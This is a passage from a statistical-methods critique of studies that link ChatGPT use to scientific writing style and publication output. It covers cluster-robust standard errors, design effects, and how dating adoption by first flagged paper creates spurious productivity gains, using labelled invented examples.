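Suppose that each cluster contains M papers and that the errors of any two papers in it have a correlation of ρ. For a treatment that is the same throughout a cluster, the variance of the estimate is larger than it would be with independent papers by a factor of

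design effect = 1 + (M − 1)ρ.

The standard error grows by the square root of this factor. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) stress in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that even very small correlations can matter when clusters are large. The invented examples below all use a correlation of 0.0005.

| Papers per country | Design effect | Standard error multiplied by | Equivalent number of independent papers |
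|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 140 |
| 1,500 | 1.75 | 1.32 | 857 |
| 15,000 | 8.50 | 2.92 | 1,765 |
| 150,000 | 76.00 | 8.72 | 1,974 |

With 15,000 papers per country and a correlation of ρ = 0.0005 between papers from the same country, the standard error is about 2.9 times larger than it would be if the papers were independent. Collecting ten times as many papers per country would barely reduce the standard error, because a country's papers can never provide more information than 1/ρ = 2,000 independent papers.

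A correlation of 0.0005 is too small to notice in a graph. If the AI share has a standard deviation of 0.10 across papers, shocks that typically move a country's average by 0.002 are enough to produce that correlation. If each country's share of the papers stays the same, permanent differences between countries cancel out, and only shocks that change between the two periods matter.

Duplicated observations, a problem in the convergence study by Filimonovic and colleagues, are the extreme case of correlation within clusters. Two copies of a paper have a correlation of 1, so including every paper twice adds no information and gives a design effect of 2.

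### A test with fictitious laws

Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, used the wages of about 540,000 American women from 1979 to 1999 to measure how often such errors produce false findings. They picked a year and 25 states at random, pretended those states had passed a law that year, and estimated its effect with a DiD. They repeated this at least 200 times for each method. Since the laws did not exist, a sound test at the 5 per cent level should find an effect about 5 per cent of the time.

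| Method | 50 states | 10 states | 6 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering | 67.5% | – | – |
| Clustering by state and year | 44% | – | – |
| Clustering by state | 6.3% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| One average per state before the law and one after | 5.3% | 5.3% | 6.8% |

Clustering by state and year allows the errors of women in Ohio in 1990 to be correlated, but it treats errors in Ohio in 1990 and Ohio in 1991 as unrelated. A state with unusually high wages one year tended to have them the next year too (the correlation was 0.51). A law that starts once and stays in force can easily coincide with a run of high-wage years. When Bertrand and colleagues made the fictitious laws switch on and off at random, the false positive rate with ordinary standard errors on yearly state averages fell from over 40 per cent to 5 per cent.

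ChatGPT remained available after its release, so clustering papers by country and month would wrongly treat a country's errors in different months as independent. Each cluster should contain all of a country's papers from all four years. Persistent errors matter less in short studies, though. With five years of state averages, the false positive rate was about 8 per cent even without correcting for persistence. For a four-year study like that of Liu and colleagues, the larger danger is probably counting each paper as separate evidence.

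The last method in the table works well even with six states, but it often misses real effects. When Bertrand and colleagues added a true wage effect of 2 per cent, this method detected it 16 per cent of the time with 50 states and 6.5 per cent with ten.

### Clustering where treatment is assigned

Errors can be correlated among papers from the same journal, country, subfield or month, so researchers cannot choose clusters from correlation alone. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2023), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the choice depends on how the data were sampled and how treatment was assigned. Their rule is to cluster at the level of assignment unless the researcher sampled whole clusters. If all farmers in a village get the same treatment, the village is the cluster. If a lottery assigns individual workers to a training programme, clustering by state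 makes the confidence intervals too wide, even if wages are correlated within states.

Abadie and colleagues show how much clustering can change standard errors, using census data on 2,632,838 Americans in 52 clusters (the states, Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico). One regression compares earnings in places where at least 55 per cent of residents have some college education with earnings elsewhere. The difference in log earnings is 0.102. Its standard error is 0.0012 without clustering and 0.0312 with clustering by state, so the t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) falls from 85 to 3.3. In a second regression, the treatment is whether each person went to college, which varies within states. Clustering by state gives a standard error of 0.0269, but they calculate that 0.0035 is more accurate.

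The biomedical data have a similar number of observations, and the language label, like the first treatment, is the same for everyone in a country. The rule therefore suggests clustering standard errors by country, even with journal or subfield fixed effects.

Languages were not randomly assigned to countries, so the rule relies on a thought experiment in which different countries could have been English-speaking. That thought experiment is relevant to claims about language, but it is unnecessary for the descriptive claim that, in this archive, the AI share rose more in papers from one list of countries than in papers from another. The standard error of 0.003 may be reasonable for the descriptive claim, but it is too small for the claim that language explains the gap.

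Comparisons between junior and senior authors depend less on country clustering, because both work in every country and a shock that affects them equally cancels out. A formula in the 2017 version of the paper by Abadie and colleagues shows how much less. The variance grows by a factor of about

1 + ρₑ × ρ_w × M,

where ρₑ is the correlation of the errors within a country and ρ_w is the correlation of the treatment. For the language label, ρ_w is 1. If it is 0.02 for seniority, the example with 15,000 papers gives a factor of 1.15, and the standard error grows by only 7 per cent. This formula can be badly wrong when effects differ between clusters, so it is less reassuring if the gap between juniors and seniors varies a lot from country to country. Still, the finding that less established authors' AI share rose faster has firmer statistical support than the gap between country groups.

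### What clustering by journal captures

Liu and colleagues cluster standard errors by journal in their main regressions, which accounts for some of the correlation between papers. Papers in the same journal share editors, reviewers, topics and rules about AI. If a journal's authors adopt AI unusually fast, their papers' errors will be correlated even with journal fixed effects. Clustering by journal also captures some country shocks, because most authors in a national journal come from one country.

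Clustering by journal misses country shocks that affect many journals. Suppose a country's 15,000 papers appear in 1,000 journals, 15 in each. Journal clustering allows a paper's error to be correlated with those of the 14 other papers from that country in the same journal, but assumes no correlation with the remaining 14,985. With the earlier correlation of 0.0005, it captures a design effect of 1 + 14 × 0.0005 = 1.007. The reported standard error would hardly change, although the true uncertainty is almost three times as large.

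The regressions with author constants also cluster by journal, so they have the same problem. The regressions on each scientist's highest AI share are not clustered. Their standard error of 0.001 for the gap among first authors is calculated as if all 163,045 scientists were independent.

Two-way clustering by country and journal would allow for errors shared within countries and within journals. Liu and colleagues do not report this or clustering by country alone.

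### When a few countries supply most papers

Liu and colleagues list 55 English-speaking countries and territories, but places like Anguilla and Kiribati publish very little biomedical research. If w is a country's share of its group's papers, the effective number of countries in the group is 1/Σw². Suppose that shocks to countries' AI shares have a standard deviation of s. When a group has many papers, the standard error of the gap is approximately

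s × √(Σw² in one group + Σw² in the other).

This formula does not include the number of papers. In the invented cases below, s is 0.02 and each group has 20 countries. In each group, one country supplies the share in the first column, and the other 19 split the rest equally.

| Largest country's share of its group | Effective number of countries per group | Standard error of the gap | t-value for a gap of 0.023 |
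|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.0 | 0.006 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 8.6 | 0.010 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 0.015 | 1.6 |

Shocks of this size are plausible, since the rises in China and the Netherlands, both in the non-English-speaking group, differed by 0.067. The gap of 0.023 would lose significance at the 5 per cent level if its standard error exceeded about 0.012, four times the reported value. Liu and colleagues do not report how many papers each country supplied, so readers cannot tell which row is closest to the study's data.

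Leaving out the largest countries one at a time would show how much the gap depends on them. One can roughly estimate the effect of leaving out China, where the AI share rose by 0.102, from the regression's average rises of 0.078 in non-English-speaking countries and 0.055 in English-speaking ones.

| China's share of the non-English-speaking group (assumed) | Average rise in the group's other countries | Gap without China |
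|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.072 | 0.017 |
| 30% | 0.068 | 0.013 |
| 40% | 0.062 | 0.007 |

The results are approximate because China's figure is a raw rise, while the others come from a regression with controls. They still suggest that a substantial part of the gap could reflect something particular to China. Leaving out the United States, which probably supplies the most papers in the English-speaking group, would be an equally useful check on that group.

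The correlation with English proficiency is stronger evidence here because it counts each country once, so China has no more influence than Portugal. Its p-value is still below 0.001, though this is probably too small as well, because neighbouring countries tend to have similar schools, languages and research systems. But the correlation makes it unlikely that one or two large countries produced the whole pattern. The direction of the difference between countries is therefore more certain than its size, and the interval of 0.017 to 0.029 is probably much too narrow.

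### Methods for a small number of clusters

Clustering standard errors by country is a first step, but the usual formula can be unreliable when there are few clusters or when some are much larger than others. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) explains that the number of treated units matters, not their proportion. Three treated countries are too few whether the comparison group has 10 countries or 200.

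A cluster jackknife leaves out one country at a time, re-estimates the gap and calculates a standard error from the variation between the results. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) examines a DiD method for treatments that start at different times. In its simulations, the jackknife was always much more reliable than the standard methods, but it could still produce too many false positives when few clusters received the treatment. The jackknife also shows how the estimate changes without China or the United States.

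MacKinnon and colleagues recommend a wild cluster bootstrap in most cases. The researcher first fits the regression with the gap forced to zero and keeps the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted AI shares. A coin toss for each country then determines whether all its residuals keep or reverse their signs. Adding these residuals to the predictions creates an artificial data set with no true gap, in which papers from the same country still share errors. The researcher repeats this thousands of times and checks how often the artificial data produce a t-value as large as the real one.

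Researchers can also reassign the language label at random. They keep each country's papers together, randomly choose which countries to call English-speaking, recalculate the gap, and repeat this many times. If few random labellings give a gap as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. In the working-paper version of their study, Bertrand and colleagues report that a test of this kind, based on fictitious laws, works well whatever the sample size.

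As an invented example of the permutation test, suppose the AI share rises by 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 in three English-speaking countries and by 0.07, 0.08 and 0.10 in three others. There are 20 ways to label three of the six countries as English-speaking. The real labelling gives the largest gap, and swapping the two groups gives an equal gap in the opposite direction, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With three countries in each group, even a perfect separation is not significant at the 5 per cent level. With ten in each group there are 184,756 labellings, so much smaller p-values are possible.

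This test assumes that every labelling is equally likely. That is questionable when English-speaking countries differ systematically from other countries in income or region, and shuffling labels only among similar countries would make the assumption more believable. If one country supplies half of a group's papers, comparing t-values is also better than comparing raw gaps, because the raw gap depends heavily on which group that country is assigned to.

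### The standard error in the physics study

The physics study has the opposite problem in its choice of clusters. Xu and colleagues report a t-value of 4.64 for their main estimate of 1.05 points on the Grammarly score. Their before-and-after tests imply much more uncertainty, as shown by the standard errors we get from dividing each change by its t-value.

| | Change in score | t-value | Standard error |
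|---|---|---|---|
| Non-English-speaking countries (331 authors) | 1.47 | 2.73 | 0.54 |
| English-speaking countries (170 authors) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Difference | 1.12 | 1.27 | 0.88 |

Because the two groups contain different authors, the standard error of the difference is √(0.54² + 0.70²) = 0.88. The t-value is 1.12/0.88, or about 1.3, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.6 to 2.9. The regression's t-value implies a standard error of 1.05/4.64 = 0.23, about a quarter as large. Such a reduction would normally require about 15 times as much data, but the regression uses the same authors and abstracts, and weighting them somewhat differently could hardly account for the gap.

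Xu and colleagues do not state how they clustered their standard errors, but the significance stars in their tables are a clue. One star marks significance at the 10 per cent level, two at 5 per cent and three at 1 per cent. The t-value needed for each star depends on the degrees of freedom, which measure how much independent information the test uses.

| Degrees of freedom | One star | Two stars | Three stars |
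|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.02 | 2.57 | 4.03 |
| 6 | 1.94 | 2.45 | 3.71 |
| 7 | 1.89 | 2.36 | 3.50 |
| Over 1,000 | 1.65 | 1.96 | 2.58 |

In the main results, a t-value of 1.96 has one star, which requires at least six degrees of freedom. A t-value of 3.66 has only two stars, which requires at most six, so the tests must have used exactly six. Statistical software usually sets the degrees of freedom to the number of clusters minus one, so the regression probably had seven clusters.

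The identity of those clusters can only be inferred. Language families are the obvious candidate because the study sorts authors that way, but it names only five groups. In the regression comparing English speakers with Finnish and Hungarian speakers, the significance stars fit two degrees of freedom, or three clusters, as if each language were its own cluster. But one cluster per language would give far more than seven clusters in the full sample. The exact grouping is unclear, though both counts are compatible with all English-speaking authors forming a single cluster.

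Putting the whole comparison group, the English-speaking authors, in a single cluster would make the standard error far too small. The clustered formula sums the residuals within each cluster and squares the total. The regression fits the comparison group's average change exactly, so that group's residuals sum to zero. The formula therefore treats the group's change of 0.35 as known exactly, although its standard error is 0.70.

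The before-and-after tests allow a rough reconstruction with five language groups as clusters. The last column takes each group's change, subtracts the average change for its side of the comparison (1.47 for the non-English-speaking groups and 0.35 for English), and multiplies the result by the number of authors.

| Language group | Authors | Change in score | Sum of residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
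| Romance | 194 | 1.44 | −5 |
| Germanic, other than English | 101 | 1.28 | −19 |
| Slavic, Greek and other Indo-European | 27 | 0.68 | −21 |
| Finnish or Hungarian | 9 | 6.50 | +45 |
| English | 170 | 0.35 | 0 |

The squares of these sums add up to about 2,890. The square root of that total, divided by the number of non-English-speaking authors (331), is 0.16, and the usual correction for five clusters raises this to 0.18. That is close to the 0.23 implied by the regression and far below 0.88. Clustering by language family would therefore produce a standard error of about the size Xu and colleagues report, though this does not prove that they clustered that way.

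If all the study's standard errors are too small by a similar factor, the t-value for the reduction in writing issues would fall from 5.93 to about 1.5, making that result uncertain too. Clustering by the study's 32 countries would better match how it assigns papers to groups, but the United States supplies 461 of the 643 papers in the English-speaking group. Even with better standard errors, the study would mostly compare physicists in the United States with physicists in other countries.

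## Comparing detected adopters with other authors

Comparing countries shows only how much more one group of authors changed than another, because both groups use AI. Some researchers instead compare authors who appear to use AI with authors who do not. If the comparison group does not in fact use AI, the DiD estimates the effect of AI on the people who use it.

ChatGPT users are hard to identify, so researchers class authors as detected adopters if their papers contain enough traces of AI. They usually measure the outcome from the same papers, most often by counting how many each author writes. Someone who writes ten papers has more chances to leave a trace than someone who writes one. Filimonovic and colleagues describe an early example in their study of social scientists. Hao and colleagues (2024) counted scientists with at least one AI-assisted paper as adopters and found that they published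 67.4 per cent more than others. Part of that difference would exist even if AI had no effect on output.

Author constants remove permanent differences in output, but not the link between a productive spell and the chance of detection during that spell.

### Dating adoption by the first flagged paper

The best-known study of this kind is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, published in Science in December 2025 by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024. They estimated the AI share of each abstract from its word frequencies and flagged abstracts above a threshold. They counted an author as an adopter from the month of the author's first flagged abstract.

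Because authors adopt in different months, Kusumegi and colleagues use a stacked DiD. For each month, they build a data set of the authors whose abstracts were first flagged that month and some authors whose abstracts were never flagged. They then estimate one regression on all the data sets together. This design avoids comparing later adopters with authors who have already adopted.

After adoption, adopters' output rose by 36.2 per cent on arXiv, 52.9 per cent on bioRxiv and 59.8 per cent on SSRN, relative to authors without a flagged abstract. The increase was larger for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43.0 per cent on arXiv and almost 90 per cent on the other two servers. For researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it ranged from 23.7 per cent on arXiv to 46.2 per cent on SSRN. Kusumegi and colleagues say they do not identify a causal effect,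 and that the adoption date may depend on productivity.

### More papers, more chances of a flag

That last caveat turned out to matter a great deal. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, show that dating adoption this way produces an apparent gain even if AI has no effect. Suppose the detector flags each paper with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of at least one flag in a month with n papers is

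q(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 10 per cent of papers are flagged, a month with one paper has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flag, and a month with four papers has a 34 per cent chance. An author's first flag therefore tends to come in a productive month. The months between ChatGPT's release and the first flag contain no flagged papers by definition, so they tend to be unproductive.

A hypothetical author whose habits never change writes one paper in half of all months and four in the other half, at random. The flag rate is again 10 per cent.

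| Period | Condition on the month | Average papers per month |
|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT's release | none | 2.50 |
| After the release, before the first flag | no flagged paper | 2.26 |
| Month of the first flag | at least one flagged paper | 3.32 |
| After the first flag | none | 2.50 |

The author's output seems to rise permanently by 10 per cent relative to the month before the first flag. Comparison with similar authors who never have a flagged paper does not correct this, because their average is 2.26 in every month after the release, which leaves no rise to subtract.

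Using the years before ChatGPT as the baseline would not help either if the comparison group stays the same. The adopters' average would stay at 2.50 while the others' would fall from 2.50 to 2.26, which again leaves a gap of 10 per cent. An event study of this example would also look convincing, because the two groups have the same average in every month before the first flag and differ afterwards.

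The size of the false gain has a simple formula if an author's papers arrive at random at a constant average rate of μ a month (a Poisson distribution). Unflagged papers then arrive at a rate of μ(1 − p), and this is the average in a month without flags. After adoption, the average returns to μ. The regression measures changes in logarithms, so the false gain is

log μ − log[μ(1 − p)] = −log(1 − p).

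The gain depends only on the flag rate, not on how many papers the author writes. A flag rate of 10 per cent gives a gain of 0.105 log points, or about 11 per cent, and a rate of 30 per cent gives 0.357 log points, or about 43 per cent.

Even with a perfect detector, a study can date adoption too late. Suppose a scientist starts using ChatGPT in January and posts the next paper in April. A study that dates adoption by the first AI-assisted paper would place it in April and count the three months without papers as time before adoption.

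### A simulation and three placebo tests

Kusumegi and colleagues left the month of adoption out of their main graph. Renault and colleagues reran the original code with that month included and found that output jumped sharply in that month. A jump is expected under the timing rule, because the month of an author's first flag must contain at least one paper. For an author who averages one paper every four months, that is at least four times the usual monthly output.

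Renault and colleagues then simulated 100,000 authors over 30 months, with constant average productivity and no effect of AI, and repeated this 1,000 times. When they dated adoption from each author's first flag, the usual test at the 5 per cent level found a positive effect in 99.8 per cent of runs, compared with 4.9 per cent when they assigned adoption dates at random.

To see whether this also happens in real data, they rebuilt the arXiv analysis from public records, using their own version of the detector. They then either replaced the detector with rules that contain no information about AI use or moved the analysis to a period before ChatGPT existed.

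| What sets the adoption date | Average estimate after adoption (logarithms) |
|---|---|
| First abstract flagged by the AI detector | 0.36 |
| First abstract flagged at random | 0.30 |
| First abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find" | 0.37 |
| AI detector, with December 2020 as a pretend release date | 0.11 |

The estimate for random flags is the average of three estimates, which were 0.16, 0.31 and 0.44 at flag rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. The formula gives 0.11, 0.22 and 0.36, so the false gains are somewhat larger in the real data than in the Poisson model, perhaps because scientists' papers come in bunches.

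The pretend release date gives the smallest estimate but the cleanest test, because ChatGPT cannot have affected the result. Renault and colleagues attribute the small estimate to the detector flagging fewer abstracts when nobody is using ChatGPT.

These tests show that the original event study would have found a gain even if there were none. They do not show that the true gain is zero, and the comment does not claim that it is. In the version published in PNAS, *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet report another placebo test, with "inverted treatment", that gives a similar pattern.

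### How much of the gain survives

In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (August 2026), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues accepted that the timing problem is real but argued that it cannot explain their whole result. Since the false gain depends on the flag rate, they compared their detector with random flags at the same rate. At a lenient threshold, an estimated AI share above 0.1, the detector flagged 14.7 per cent of papers, and its estimate exceeded that of random flags by 0.119 (95 per cent interval 0.068 to 0.169). At a strict threshold of 0.5, it flagged 5.4 per cent of papers, and the excess was 0.183 (0.121 to 0.244).

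The two teams draw different conclusions from similar figures. In the reconstruction by Renault and colleagues, random flags gave 0.16 at a rate of 10 per cent and 0.31 at 20 per cent, so a rate of 14.7 per cent should give about 0.23. Subtracting this from their estimate of 0.36 leaves 0.13, close to the excess of 0.119. By this calculation, the artefact makes up almost two thirds of the estimate, though Kusumegi and colleagues call it small relative to the association.

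They reply that random flags overstate the artefact. If AI raises output, adopters write more papers and collect more random flags, so the placebo picks up part of the real effect. As evidence, they show that detected adopters are 1.3 to 1.5 times as common among authors with a placebo flag as expected by chance, and that some of this overlap remains among authors with similar output in 2020 and 2021.

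The argument is sound, but the evidence for it is weak. Authors with the same earlier output still differ, for many reasons, in how many papers they write later. Each additional paper raises the chance of both kinds of flag, so the overlap would exist even if AI had no effect. Even the Poisson formula, which no real effect can influence, gives 0.16 at a flag rate of 14.7 per cent, more than two fifths of 0.36.

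Kusumegi and colleagues also tried designs that should avoid the timing problem. The table converts their estimates to percentages. Where there are two figures, the first uses the lenient threshold and the second uses the strict one.

| Comparison | Rise in output | Same method before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Detector against random flags at the same rate | 13%, 20% | – |
| Authors flagged in 2023, January–June 2024 against January–June 2022 | 17.3%, 25.1% | −0.9%, 0.0% |
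| Authors with a first flag against authors with equal output that month and no flag so far | 7% | not significant in any month |
| Abstracts with the highest AI shares against those with the lowest, flagging 0.2% of papers | 15.3% | zero or negative |

The before-and-after comparison uses 2023 only to classify authors, so the months it compares are not selected for having or lacking a flag. But it has no comparison group, so any general rise in submissions between 2022 and 2024 would count as an effect of AI. Adding authors who published in 2023 without a flag would help with this. The middle of 2023 is also closer to early 2024 than to early 2022. If productive spells last for a year or so, authors who were busy in 2023 would still be busier in early 2024 than they had been in early 2022. The result of about zero before ChatGPT suggests that this bias is small.

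The comparison in the third row is the most convincing. Suppose two authors each post four papers in May 2023, and neither has had a paper flagged before. One of the first author's papers is flagged, but none of the second author's are. If flags were random, the two should have the same output afterwards, because they posted the same number of papers that month and neither had been flagged before. Instead, authors with a flagged paper went on to publish about 7 per cent more (0.068 in logarithms, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.053 to 0.083).

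Kusumegi and colleagues call this a lower bound because some authors in the comparison group adopt AI later, which may raise their output too. That is right if the two groups' output would otherwise have followed the same trend, but it can be wrong if not. For example, a scientist who has just hired three doctoral students will write more papers next year and may also have more reason to try ChatGPT, so part of the 7 per cent could be due to the new students.

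They also related each author's output in a quarter to the average AI share of the author's papers in the previous quarter, which required no adoption date. After ChatGPT's release, the relationship was positive for all three measures of AI use (p < 0.001). Before the release, it was negative but not statistically significant. The average share is a better measure of use than the first flagged paper because it does not rise just because an author writes more papers.

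Together, the new estimates are good evidence that authors who use AI more have since published more. Most of the estimates are much smaller than the original 36.2 per cent. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that any of them is causal, and say that their claim is about the existence and direction of the association, not its exact size.

### Whether non-native speakers gain more

The comparison between language groups is less reliable than the overall association because the false gain is larger in a group whose abstracts the detector flags more often. If the detector flags 20 per cent of papers by authors at Asian institutions and 10 per cent of those by authors in English-speaking countries, the formula gives false gains of 25 and 11 per cent. Authors at Asian institutions would then seem to benefit much more from AI even if neither group benefited.

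The detector probably flags non-native speakers more often, either because they use AI more or because it reacts more strongly to their use. The response by Kusumegi and colleagues does not repeat the new comparisons for separate language groups, so the claim that AI raises non-native speakers' output more still rests on the original event study. A simple test would compare each group's estimate with the estimate from random flags assigned at that group's own rate.

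### Matching on earlier output

Filimonovic and colleagues used the publication database Scopus to follow authors in economics, psychology and other social sciences from 2021 to 2024. They counted an author as a user if words associated with AI made up a larger share of the author's titles and abstracts in 2023 and 2024 than in 2021 and 2022. This method avoids dating adoption by an author's first flag. It identified 8,120 users and 75,547 others.

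They then matched each user to three other authors with similar journals, career length, gender, field, country and numbers of papers in 2021 and in 2022, which gave a comparison group of 24,360. The table shows the difference between the two groups relative to 2022.

| Year | Coefficient on log(papers + 1) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | −0.007 | 0.006 |
| 2023 | 0.149 | 0.008 |
| 2024 | 0.361 | 0.008 |

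Filimonovic and colleagues describe this as a rise in output of 15 per cent in 2023 and 36 per cent in 2024. But the coefficients measure changes in the logarithm of the number of papers plus one. They add one because some authors published nothing in a year. For somebody who would otherwise have written three papers in 2024, a coefficient of 0.361 means about 4.7 papers, an increase of 58 per cent.

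An effect this large is suspicious, and the definition of a user could explain it. The definition relies on papers from after the release, so authors who write more in those years have more chances to qualify. The listed words were rare before 2023, and using one of them in a single later abstract is usually enough to qualify.

Suppose all authors in the sample had the same output before 2023. Over the next two years, half of them write two papers each and half write eight, for reasons unrelated to AI. Each paper has a 2 per cent chance of getting its author labelled a "user".

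| Papers in 2023–2024 (invented) | Chance of counting as a user |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4% |
| 8 | 15% |

About 9 per cent of the authors would count as users, roughly the same share as in the actual data before matching. These users would average 6.7 papers and the others 4.8, so AI would seem to have raised users' output by 40 per cent even though it had no effect.

Filimonovic and colleagues attribute the growth from 2023 to 2024 to users' growing experience and to publication delays, but it could also come from how they identified users. They selected words whose frequency had at least tripled between 2022 and 2024, so most of the papers that led to authors being classified as users probably date from 2024. Authors who published a lot that year would then be more likely to be counted as users.

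The data from before ChatGPT support this explanation. In the unmatched sample, future users published an average of 2.87 papers in 2021, compared with 2.04 for other authors. In 2022, they published 3.34, compared with 2.18. Users' lead therefore grew from 41 to 53 per cent, although ChatGPT was available for only one month of 2022.

Matching hides this difference without removing its cause. Filimonovic and colleagues report that the groups had different trends before the release in the unmatched sample but not in the matched one, and take this as support for parallel trends. However, they chose a comparison group whose output matched that of users in both 2021 and 2022, so the change between those years is nearly the same in both groups by construction. The coefficient for 2021 is therefore almost certain to be close to zero, even if the groups were about to diverge for reasons unrelated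 to AI.

Matching on past output can also create a spurious effect through regression to the mean. Suppose users typically write three papers a year and other authors typically write two, with good and bad years in both groups. To match the users, the researcher picks other authors who wrote three papers in both 2021 and 2022. Some of them always write that much, but some just had two good years. As a group, they might average 2.6 papers in 2023, while users still average three. The DiD would then show a gain of 0.4 papers, or 15 per cent, even if AI had no effect.

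Filimonovic and colleagues checked their results with other lists of words, stricter definitions of a user, and one or two matches per user instead of three. The estimates hardly changed, but every version still defines users by their later papers and matches on output in 2021 and 2022. Matching on output in 2019 and 2020 only would be more informative, because it would leave 2021 and 2022 for a real test of parallel trends. Repeating the study with equally rare words that have nothing to do with AI would also be more informative.

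They also found a larger gain in countries where the main language is distant from English (a 2024 coefficient of 0.448) than in native English-speaking countries (0.316). Unequal detection explains less here than in the event study. In the invented example, doubling the chance of detection per paper from 2 to 4 per cent raises the false gain only from 40 to 44 per cent. But the false gain also grows if output varies more from author to author, and that variation could well differ between countries.

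### When one abstract supplies both the flag and the outcome

In their study of convergence towards US English, Filimonovic and colleagues compare papers instead of authors. They flag a paper by keywords in its title and abstract, and calculate its similarity score from the same text. Their sample is papers with at least one author in a non-English-speaking country. Relative to 2022, similarity to American papers rose more for flagged papers than for unflagged ones, by 0.15 per cent in 2023 and 0.4 per cent in 2024. The 2024 figure corresponds to a coefficient of 0.004, or about an eighth of a standard deviation.

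As in Cong and Zhu's comparison, almost all the flagged papers from before the release are false positives, written by people who used words like "showcase" without AI. These papers already had similarity scores 0.004 higher than other papers. By 2024, most flagged papers probably involved AI, so the regression treats two different sets of papers as one group.

This can produce convergence even if nobody's writing changes. In the next table, most papers score 0.820, and papers by people who always used the listed words score 0.824. Papers by another group, who adopt AI in 2023, score 0.828 both before and after adoption, perhaps because these authors work on topics that are popular in the United States.

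| Average similarity (invented) | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged papers | 0.8240 | 0.8270 |
| Unflagged papers | 0.8208 | 0.8200 |
| Gap | 0.0032 | 0.0070 |

Future adopters write a tenth of the unflagged papers in 2022 and three quarters of the flagged papers by 2024. This movement of authors from the unflagged group to the flagged group widens the gap by 0.0038, almost exactly the reported effect.

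The flat coefficient between 2021 and 2022, before the release, cannot rule this out because hardly anyone moved between the groups in those years. The regression includes a constant for each journal in each year, which removes many differences in topic but not differences between AI adopters and other authors within a journal. Adding a constant for each author would help remove those.

American papers, the benchmark, also contain more AI-assisted writing than before. To address this, Filimonovic and colleagues compared all papers with American papers from 2021, and separately with American papers not flagged for AI use. The results were similar, so AI use in the benchmark does not explain them.

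The result is less reassuring under a stricter definition of a flag. Requiring two of the listed words, and dropping papers with exactly one, made the effect for 2023 disappear and the one for 2024 smaller. The stricter rule should leave fewer papers written without AI among those flagged, so a real effect of AI ought to become larger. In the new comparisons by Kusumegi and colleagues, the association did grow at the stricter threshold.

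The number of observations also overstates the size of the sample, which has 5.65 million papers but 14,315,948 rows, because each paper appears once for every combination of country and field. A paper with authors in three countries, in a journal that belongs to two fields, appears six times. Clustering by journal prevents these copies from making the standard errors too small, because all copies of a paper belong to the same journal. But a paper with six rows still counts six times as much as a paper with one, so international teams have too much influence on the average. The coefficient for 2024 is 0.003 for international teams and 0.005 for domestic ones, so this extra weight probably makes the overall estimate slightly too small.

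### The highest AI share and the number of papers

Liu and colleagues also relate AI use to output among biomedical scientists. For each scientist who published both before and after ChatGPT's release, they regress the change in the number of papers on the change in the highest AI share among that person's papers. The coefficient is 2.456 for first authors and 3.334 for corresponding authors, so an increase of 0.10 in the highest share is associated with about 0.25 and 0.33 more papers over two years, respectively.

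They chose the highest share because many scientists published only a few papers in each period, and they describe it as the strongest signal of AI use. But publishing more papers tends to raise a scientist's highest share even when their habits stay the same.

An invented example shows how strong this link can be. Suppose every scientist wrote two papers before ChatGPT's release, each with a measured AI share of 0.05. Afterwards, half write one paper and half write three, for reasons unrelated to AI. Each new paper has a 20 per cent chance of an AI share of 0.30 and otherwise has a share of 0.05.

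| Highest AI share after the release | Average number of papers |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.78 |
| 0.30 | 2.42 |

Dividing the difference of 0.64 papers by the difference of 0.25 in the AI share gives a coefficient of about 2.6. This is slightly more than Liu and colleagues report for first authors, even though AI does not affect anyone's output in the example.

The period before the release adds to the problem because scientists who wrote many papers in 2021 and 2022 have a higher starting maximum, as false positives vary from paper to paper. Their AI share then seems to rise less, and their output also has more room to fall. Controlling for cumulative publications, as Liu and colleagues do, does not hold constant the number of papers in each period.

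The coefficient for first authors is also smaller in English-speaking countries, by 0.382. The same mechanical link could explain part of this difference. If the chance of a high AI share in the example is 15 per cent instead of 20, the coefficient falls from about 2.6 to 2.4. Replacing the highest share with the average would remove most of the link, but would make the measure noisier for people with few papers. Liu and colleagues call the association modest, but without that check the regression is not good evidence even of an association between AI use and output.

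### Observing use instead of inferring it

Non-users are also becoming scarce. Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimates that 89 per cent of open-access biomedical papers had an excess of AI-associated words by the end of 2025. If that rate applied independently to each paper, only about one in a thousand authors with three papers would have written all three without AI help. In recent data, authors without a detected AI paper are therefore mostly people who publish little or whose AI use the detector misses.

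Records of actual use would let researchers date adoption from a scientist's first message instead of from a publication, and so correctly count the months before the next paper. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages about science. However, these scientists signed up for the plan themselves and may already have used other AI tools.

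Exposure can also be measured independently of the outcome. Kusumegi and colleagues compared people who reached arXiv through Bing, which added an AI chatbot in February 2023, with people who came through Google. After the chatbot was added, Bing users opened books at a 26.3 per cent higher rate relative to Google users. Opening a book does not make someone a Bing user, so this comparison avoids the flaw in the productivity estimates. However, the chatbot may have attracted new users to Bing with different reading habits. To study output, Filimonovic and colleagues suggest randomised trials or studies of universities that changed their rules on access to AI. If a university gave some departments access a year before others, for example, the date of access would not depend on how many papers each scientist wrote.
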